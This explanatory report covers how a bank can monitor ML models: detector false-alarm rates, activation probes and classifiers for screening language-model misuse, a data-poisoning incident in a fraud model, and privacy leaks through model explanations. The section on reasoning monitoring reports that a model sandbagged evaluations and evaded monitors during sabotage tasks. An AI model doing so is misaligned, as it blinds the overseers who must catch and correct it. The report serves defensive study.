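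A re-test of an older detector gives another reason for caution. AmI, a method from 2018, strengthens the neurons in a face-recognition network that respond to features such as eyes and noses, weakens the others, and raises an alert if this changes the network's answer. Its developers reported that it caught 97 per cent of the manipulated images in one attack. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, got 19 per cent with the same code and its default settings. They could reproduce the 97 per cent, and the results for other attacks, only by choosing a different setting for almost every attack, which a defender can't do without knowing which attack is coming.

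Ma and Ye also examined false alarms, which the original test couldn't measure because it contained only manipulated images. They ran a strong attack on 6,705 images. At a sensitive setting, the detector flagged all 1,320 images that had fooled the face-recognition network, but also 4,948 of the 5,385 that the network still recognised correctly. Results varied with the operating system and software framework. The bank should therefore fix a detector's settings before testing it, and test it on normal payments as well as manipulated ones.

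For one type of model, though not an ordinary fraud model, a proof can replace some of this testing. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) covers ensembles in which many classifiers vote and each uses only a random group of features. If an attacker flips the result by changing a limited number of features, the proof guarantees that at least a certain number of the changed features will appear among the top attributions. Changing a feature can affect only the classifiers that use it. If each classifier uses three of 30 features, one feature reaches 10 per cent of the votes, so changing it could flip a 55 per cent majority but not a 65 per cent one. Any vote that switched came from a classifier that used a changed feature, which helps the attribution method identify that feature.

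These detectors are also designed to catch one kind of evasion, in which small, calculated changes push an input across the model's decision boundary. By contrast, a thief who splits a purchase into ordinary amounts makes real payments of a common kind, and the attributions for those payments are probably ordinary too.

### False alarms when misuse is rare

Misuse is usually much rarer than sensitive tables, so false alarms are an even bigger problem here than in automatic labelling. Suppose 100 of a million requests are malicious, and a detector catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

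100 × 0.95 = 95 true alerts

999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false alerts

Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts are real, or about one in 106. Checking them all at five minutes each would take about 840 hours. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 10,500. None of the detectors above comes close to that rate. The SHAP detector for network traffic wrongly flagged 45 inputs in 10,000, which would mean about 4,500 false alerts per million inputs.

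Operators can run a second, more resource-intensive check on only the flagged requests. If it catches 90 per cent of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, about 86 true alerts and 100 false ones remain. These figures assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both wrongly flag the same unusual but honest customers, the second check removes fewer false alerts.

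The bank can also count alerts per account. Suppose 50,000 accounts each send 20 requests, and all 100 malicious requests come from five of them. A legitimate account has a 0.1 per cent chance of three or more false alerts, so a rule that flags accounts with at least three alerts would flag about 50 legitimate accounts and almost certainly all five malicious ones. One in eleven flagged accounts would then be malicious. An attacker can spread the requests over more accounts, but each new account takes time to create and may leave other traces.

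### Activation probes on language models

The operator of a language model faces the same problem of rare misuse, and checking every request with another large model can double the operator's costs. A probe is much cheaper because it uses activations the deployed model has already computed.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared them with Gemini models that read each request and judged it. The weighted error in these results counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack:

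| Detector | Weighted error (%) | Attacks missed in very long inputs (%) | Disguised attacks missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04 | 6.06 | 20.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21 | 13.42 | 33.87 |
| Selected probe | 2.64 | 3.03 | 42.46 |
| Simple averaging probe | 6.18 | 99.13 | 47.56 |

The simple probe averages its score over the whole input, so a harmful sentence in a very long document hardly affects the result. The selected probe averages over short stretches of text and uses the highest average. It performed almost as well as the language models at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost, but it missed 42 per cent of the attacks that the researchers had disguised to avoid detection.

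Using Gemini 2.5 Flash only for the 8 per cent of requests about which the probe was least certain gave a lower error than using either detector alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) is more favourable to probes, which beat both larger language models and smaller models built for safety checks in its preliminary tests.

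Anthropic uses a similar two-stage design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). A probe screens all traffic, and a combination of a probe and a separate classifier examines what the first stage flags. The system flagged 0.05 per cent of production traffic, compared with 0.38 per cent for an earlier version, and used one fortieth as much computation as a single large classifier that read every exchange. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to bypass the system, no tester found a single method that got answers to all eight forbidden questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

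A rate of 0.05 per cent produces 500 flags per million requests, a manageable number for a large company. The rate doesn't show how many of the flagged requests were harmful. Both studies also come from companies testing their own systems.

A new model needs a new probe, and Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, offer a way to estimate how many labelled examples it will take. They measured a probe's error as 1 minus its AUC, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Many public test sets were too easy to be useful, since probes came close to the best possible score with only 32 examples. They therefore built harder sets from pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the answer. For telling true statements from false ones with the Qwen2.5 family of models, they found

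floor = 0.15 × N^−0.22

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N)

N is the model's size in billions of weights and D is the number of labelled examples. For a model with 7 billion weights, the formula gives an error of 0.32 with 1,000 examples and 0.14 with 10,000. For a model with 72 billion weights, it gives 0.18 with 1,000 examples. The constants differ between tasks and model families, and even within this family the formula was off by as much as 0.115. It is useful for planning, but the bank would still have to test the finished probe.

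The bank may have only a few confirmed cases of misuse to learn from. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to recognise spam and dishonest answers using one to ten positive examples. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples raised the AUC of the five best probes by about 0.05 on average, compared with using equal numbers of positives and negatives. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the benefit almost disappeared. Adding some artificial positives helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but adding too many made the probes worse. Spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, and the test sets were half positive, so these results don't show that such a probe would keep false alarms low in real traffic.

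A bank that uses a supplier's model over the internet usually can't see the model's activations, so it would have to ask what the supplier's probes detect and whether the supplier will pass on the alerts.

### Monitoring a model's written reasoning

Some companies also check the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. A monitor can look there for signs that the model is helping a user do something forbidden or exceeding its instructions. This works only if the relevant reasoning appears in the text, and Chen and colleagues' experiments with hints showed that models often leave out what influenced them.

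Monitoring a model's written reasoning may be becoming less useful. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The model's system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

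OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and it considers Astra better aligned overall than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, weaker monitoring could explain some of the drop.

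OpenAI concludes that it needs methods beyond reading a model's reasoning. For its case-note assistant, the bank should rely more on records that the model doesn't write, such as the log of which documents the assistant opened and for whom.

### A fraud-model incident from alert to retraining

Suppose the bank's monitor raises an alert on Tuesday 6 October. Among electronics shops, the merchant code's share of the attributions has risen from a baseline of 0.05 to 0.26, and the bank's limit is a rise of 0.10. Nearly all of the rise comes from one shop, where the share is 0.90. The release check had passed the model because only five of its 10,000 fixed payments were at this shop. On the two previous releases, the share among electronics shops was 0.08 and 0.14, and the 0.14 was just within the limit.

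The investigator immediately sends the shop's payments to manual review, which does little harm if the alert is false. A simpler monitor that tracks each shop's average fraud score might also have detected the problem, and the bank should run one.

Amazon suggests retraining the model, auditing upstream systems or fixing data quality in response to an alert. Retraining straight away would be a mistake if the training data is at fault, because the new model would learn the same thing again. The investigator therefore has to find out whether the payments or the model changed. The running file's hash matches the signed release, so nobody has swapped it, and the feature definitions are the same as before. The investigator then calculates the merchant code's share in the category for two models on two sets of payments:

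| Model | Payments from early September | This week's payments |
|---|---|---|
| Released 13 September | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Released 4 October | 0.24 | 0.26 |

The change in payments accounts for only 0.01 or 0.02, and the change of model for about 0.20. If the shop had simply become more popular, both models would have shown a similar rise.

The new model might still be right, for example because the shop has improved its checks on cards. Attributions can't show whether it is. *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026) notes that different kinds of fraud often produce overlapping SHAP patterns, so a pattern doesn't reveal intent. It is also unclear how much explanations help investigators in practice. Nadeem and colleagues found user tests of explanations in only 14 per cent of the cases they reviewed.

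The attributions narrow the search from the ten million payments in the training data to the 2,600 made at this shop. The trust labels then point to the fraud flags, which are rated only Medium. The reputation scores are rated Low, but the model isn't relying on them here.

The flag history shows that 640 of the 2,600 payments were first recorded as fraud, and that someone later changed their flags to legitimate. All the changes came from one account at an outside firm that processes disputes for the bank. No label alert had fired, because the column accepts Medium data and the labels themselves hadn't changed.

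This is suspicious but doesn't prove that the flags caused the model's behaviour. Standard influence functions don't work on the bank's tree-based model, so the investigator retrains it without the 640 payments. The merchant code's share at the shop falls from 0.90 to 0.07. Retraining without 640 other payments from the same shop leaves the share at 0.88, and repeated training on identical data changes it by about 0.02, so the changed flags are clearly the cause.

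Next, the investigator uses lineage to find which models used the changed fraud flags. The first changes date from 16 September, so the releases of 20 September, 27 September and 4 October were all trained on changed flags. The credit-scoring model shares some merchant features with the fraud model but never used the fraud flags, so it can stay in service.

The bank rolls back to the release of 13 September. Its rules normally block old models, so the head of model validation approves an exception with an expiry date. The bank checks the model file's signature. It also tests the model on recent payments at other shops, because that release wasn't trained on the latest kinds of fraud.

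Before retraining, the bank restores the 640 original flags from the raw dataset and checks every other flag that the same account changed. It also leaves out all of the shop's payments since 16 September until staff have reviewed them, because the affected models had been approving stolen-card payments there since 20 September. Any of those that customers haven't yet disputed are still flagged as legitimate, even though nobody falsified their flags. The new model then goes through the full release check, with 100 of the shop's older payments added to the fixed set.

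The two controls supplied different parts of the investigation, and some steps depended on neither:

| Step | What supplied it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Explainability: attributions by merchant category | The bank may learn of the problem only from customers' disputes |
| Ruling out ordinary drift | Explainability: attributions from two models on the same payments | Staff may blame new spending habits and retrain on the false flags |
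| Finding the training records | Explainability: attributions that point to one shop, followed by test retraining | Staff have to search ten million records |
| Choosing which column to check | Data classification: a trust label for each column | Staff spend as long on reliable payment details as on the flags |
| Finding the affected models | Lineage | The bank may go back one week, to another affected model |
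| Rollback | Model registry and signatures | The bank can't show that the old file is intact |
| Retraining | Raw data and lineage, with attributions to check the result | The original flags may be lost, and the fault may return |

The investigation would be harder if the criminal group had bought from its own shop instead of having someone change the flags. The attributions would still lead to the shop's payments, but a fraud specialist would have to judge whether the customers were real, perhaps by checking whether many of the cards belonged to the same few people.

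## Deciding who may see the explanations

The investigator who traced the false fraud flags could see full attributions for every payment at the shop. The same details could show a thief which features to disguise, or a curious employee what customers had bought. But a customer whose payment the bank refuses wants to know why, and EU law sometimes entitles them to an answer. So the bank has to classify its explanations, as it does its other data, and decide how much detail each audience needs.

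### What explanations reveal about the training data

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether explanations make membership inference easier. They assumed an attacker who can submit a record and receive the model's prediction and an explanation. Half the records in their tests came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

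The leak occurs because training tends to push the model's decision boundary away from the training records, so a small change to one of those records has little effect on the output. Gradients measure that effect, so they tend to be smaller for a training record than for a new one.

Researchers trained neural networks on six datasets and ran 100 attacks on each. Gradients helped the attacker on two of the datasets: shopping records with 600 features and Texas hospital stays with 6,170. The attack did no better than guessing on census records and diabetic patients' records, and it was ineffective on two image datasets.

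Overfitting explains part of the difference. The shopping model classified nearly all its training records correctly but only 75 per cent of new ones, while the census model scored 85 per cent on both. But the image models also overfitted, so overfitting isn't the whole explanation. The bank can still compare its fraud model's results on training and held-out payments, and treat a large gap as a warning.

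The explanations added little when the attacker had better information. An attacker who combined an explanation with the model's prediction and error did no better than one who used the strongest of the three alone. But a customer of the bank normally sees only whether a payment went through, so a detailed explanation could reveal more than anything else they receive.

Explanations that return training records are much riskier. Shokri and colleagues tested influence-based explanations on simple models trained on about 2,000 records. When they showed the five most influential records for each prediction, 63 per cent of the diabetic patients in the training data had their records appear in the explanations of their own predictions. For children under ten, who made up 0.2 per cent of the patients, the figure was 100 per cent. Fraud victims are also rare in the bank's data, so the bank should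 restrict influence-based explanations to its own investigators.

Later attacks are stronger. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods on image models and found up to 74.9 per cent more membership leakage than earlier work had reported. *Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues, 2026) studied counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to the input that would have altered the decision. On one of its datasets, brain recordings with only 14 features, membership inference was right 58 per cent of the time without counterfactuals and 77 per cent with them, according to *Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 attack studies. A model with few features can therefore still leak membership. The review also describes counterfactual attacks by Pawelczyk and colleagues whose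 accuracy was close to that of guessing on several datasets, so the bank would have to measure the leakage from its own model.

### How explanations help someone copy a model

A linear model shows the problem most clearly. Suppose a simple fraud score is

score = 0.002 × amount in euros + 0.15 × foreign + 0.10 × night

where "foreign" and "night" are 1 for yes and 0 for no. The gradient is (0.002, 0.15, 0.10) for every payment, and those numbers are also the model's weights. In general, if f(x) = w · x, then ∇f(x) = w, and a single gradient explanation gives away the whole model. Someone who saw only scores would need at least three of them here, and 30 for a model with 30 weights.

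Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, tested this on more complex models by training copies to match a network's outputs, with or without its gradients, and counting the queries. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, a copy needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 1,000 ordinary ones. The same type of network trained on small photographs took 100 queries with gradients and 10,000 without. For two larger networks, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold.

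SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of slightly altered inputs, helped someone copying a model almost as much as raw gradients did. In tests by Shokri and colleagues of whether attackers could tell which records a model was trained on, it gave them no advantage. A bank that has checked an explanation method for one kind of leak therefore still has to check it for the other.

Gradients are of little use for the bank's tree-based model, so *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a more relevant test. It tried to copy five types of interpretable model on six tabular datasets. Using SHAP or LIME rankings to choose which features to vary gave no systematic advantage. LIME also returns the boundaries of the ranges it sorts each feature's values into, and using these improved the match between copy and original by up to 41 percentage points. But by default the boundaries are quartiles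 of LIME's background data, so an attacker with similar data can calculate them without LIME.

Their own copying method used no explanations, yet on continuous features its copies matched the originals 7 percentage points better than those of an earlier attack that used LIME. The method needed exact probabilities from the model, similar data and knowledge of the type of model. These results may not extend to a large fraud model, but they suggest that a bank that hides its attributions while giving out exact scores is still exposed to the easier way of copying its model.

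Counterfactuals may be more dangerous for tree-based models. Khouna and colleagues recovered decision trees and random forests exactly from counterfactuals, according to Oksuz and colleagues. The method needs the nearest counterfactual within a region the attacker chooses, and Magara and colleagues note that real services rarely provide this.

### What an explanation reveals about the customer

An explanation can also disclose the payment it describes. In the linear example, SHAP compares the payment with the average, so if the average is €60, the attribution for the amount is 0.002 × (amount − 60). Anyone who knows the formula and sees an attribution of 0.48 can work out that the customer spent €300.

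Oksuz and colleagues report that Toma and Kikuchi showed exact Shapley values allow this kind of recovery for linear regression in general. Luo and colleagues recovered approximate inputs from more complex models on commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Neither attack requires the customer to be in the training data, so adding privacy protection during training doesn't prevent them. Duddu and Boutet inferred sensitive attributes such as race and sex from explanations even when the models had never received those attributes, because other features correlated with them.

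### A level for each explanation and each audience

Since outputs inherit the level of their inputs, the attributions for one payment start as Confidential. The bank can then approve less detailed versions for people who don't need the full one:

| Audience | What they see | What the bank withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Security analyst | Scores, full attributions and influential training records for assigned cases | Other cases |
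| Developer | Average attributions over large groups of payments, and full attributions for invented payments | Attributions for individual customers |
| Auditor | Full attributions for a sample, with the method, its settings and its faithfulness tests | Bulk copies to take away |
| Customer | One or two reason codes for their own payment, and a way to object | The score, the attributions and the approval threshold |
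| Public | A description of the kinds of data the model uses | Anything computed from the model |

Developers can already open the model file, so restricting what they see protects customers but doesn't keep the model secret. Auditors need the exact numbers because they can't check an explanation's faithfulness from a reason code, which is a short standard phrase such as "unusual amount for this customer".

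It would be a mistake for a bank to give the public a simplified, readable copy of a model trained on customers' payments. Naretto and colleagues found that membership inference succeeded more often on such copies than on the original black-box models, according to *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The bank also can't limit how often people query a copy they have downloaded.

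Stored explanations need the same protection as stored payments. Oksuz and colleagues recommend login checks, encryption, time limits on storage and a record of who opened each report. The bank could also delete routine reports and recompute them when needed, provided it has kept the payment record and the exact model version.

### What the defences cost in usefulness

**Coarsening** makes explanations less precise or less complete. Ben Hmida and colleagues clipped extreme attributions, hid some and added noise to others. This reduced membership leakage by 46.5 to 95 per cent, while the explanations lost at most 3.3 per cent of their measured usefulness on average. The tests covered only image models and membership inference. In a model-copying experiment by Yan and colleagues, cited by Oksuz and colleagues, slightly altering the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage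 points.

Even rounding can make an explanation harder for an analyst to check. In the earlier SHAP example, the tampered model's attributions were 0.117, 0.067 and −0.233. Rounded to one decimal place, they become 0.1, 0.1 and −0.2. The merchant code still stands out, but the total is now 0 instead of −0.05, so the analyst can no longer check it against the change in score.

Reason codes are much coarser than attributions. If the bank has 12 codes and shows one or two, there are 12 + 66 = 78 possible messages, so each message carries at most 6.3 bits of information. Thirty attributions stored at 16 bits each take up 480 bits. The customer learns the main reasons but can't tell how close the decision was.

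**Query limits** barely affect ordinary customers, who need explanations only for their own refused payments. Ten a month would be plenty. An analyst or auditor may need thousands, so the limit has to depend on the audience. Limits protect poorly when each answer is very informative, as in the digit experiment, where 10 gradients were enough. They also do little about attackers who use several accounts, and nothing about stolen reports.

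**Differentially private explanations** add noise according to a privacy budget, ε. Suppose the bank keeps each attribution between −0.5 and 0.5 and wants ε = 1 for the payment it is explaining. For one feature of one payment, it must add Laplace noise with a scale of 1, which would hide the suspicious −0.233. For an average over 10,000 customers with one payment each, a single payment can change the result by at most 0.0001, so the noise needs a scale of only 0.0001. Sharing the budget among 30 features makes the noise 30 times larger, which raises the scale for the average to only 0.003. The method therefore suits the averages that developers see but is almost useless for explaining a single refusal.

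That noise protects the payments in the explanation, but protecting the training records requires differential privacy during training. An explanation computed only from a model trained this way can't weaken the guarantee for those records, but Liu and colleagues found that such training could substantially damage accuracy and explanations. Ezzeddine and colleagues propose combining differential privacy with training on a smaller, selected set of records. None of these methods is designed to stop someone from copying the model.

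The bank should start by giving customers coarse reason codes and limiting their queries, and add differential privacy only to averages that it shares widely. It also has to protect scores and explanations together. In another of Liu and colleagues' tests, membership attacks reached an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 against a defence that disguised only the model's scores, because the attacker could still see the explanations.

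### The legal right to an explanation

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to access their personal data. If a company makes a decision solely by automated means and it has legal or similarly significant effects, the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. In its *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment of 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling the customer the extent to which different data would have changed the result might be.

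That last suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation. A bank that follows it literally may therefore have to give customers one of the more revealing kinds of explanation.

The court also limited the use of trade secrets as a reason to refuse access. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case. A national law can't generally exclude access to trade secrets. The bank may withhold its model's weights from the customer, but it needs to have a complete file ready for the authority.

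Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to significant decisions based on most of the high-risk systems the act lists, unless other EU law already provides it. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but excludes those that detect financial fraud. Article 86 could therefore cover the bank's credit-scoring model but probably not its fraud model.

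### A refused card payment

Suppose a customer on holiday tries to buy a €900 laptop. The fraud model gives the payment a score of 0.81, and the bank refuses anything above 0.70:

| Part of the score | Value |
|---|---|
| Average payment | 0.10 |
| Amount | +0.34 |
| Country | +0.22 |
| Merchant's reputation | +0.13 |
| Hour | +0.04 |
| All other features | −0.02 |
| Total | 0.81 |

The shop's terminal shows that the bank declined the payment but not why, because the person holding the card may be a thief and the shop may be dishonest. Once the customer has logged in to the bank's app, it shows two reasons: the amount is much higher than usual, and the customer has not used the card in this country before. The app also lets the customer confirm the payment or speak to someone.

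The two codes have to match the two largest attributions. If the merchant's reputation had been the largest, the bank could say that the refusal concerned the shop without revealing the shop's reputation score. The bank shouldn't substitute a more convenient reason, because the customer then couldn't correct the real mistake.

The customer may also make a request under Article 15 of the GDPR. It is unclear whether one refused payment affects the customer enough to meet the regulation's threshold, particularly if the customer can confirm the payment a minute later. The customer's case is stronger if the bank blocks the card and leaves them abroad without money. The GDPR then generally also gives them a right to human review and to contest the decision. In either case, the bank would do better to answer the request than to argue about the threshold.

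The reply could list the data the model used, describe how the amount and country raised the risk, and say that a purchase closer to the customer's usual spending would probably have gone through. The bank should check that last claim before sending the reply, by scoring the same payment with a lower amount. An exact figure, such as "€640 would have been approved", would be more useful to the customer but also to a thief with access to the account. If the customer complains that the reply is too vague, the authority can examine the full attributions, the score and the threshold, and decide how much more the bank has to disclose.
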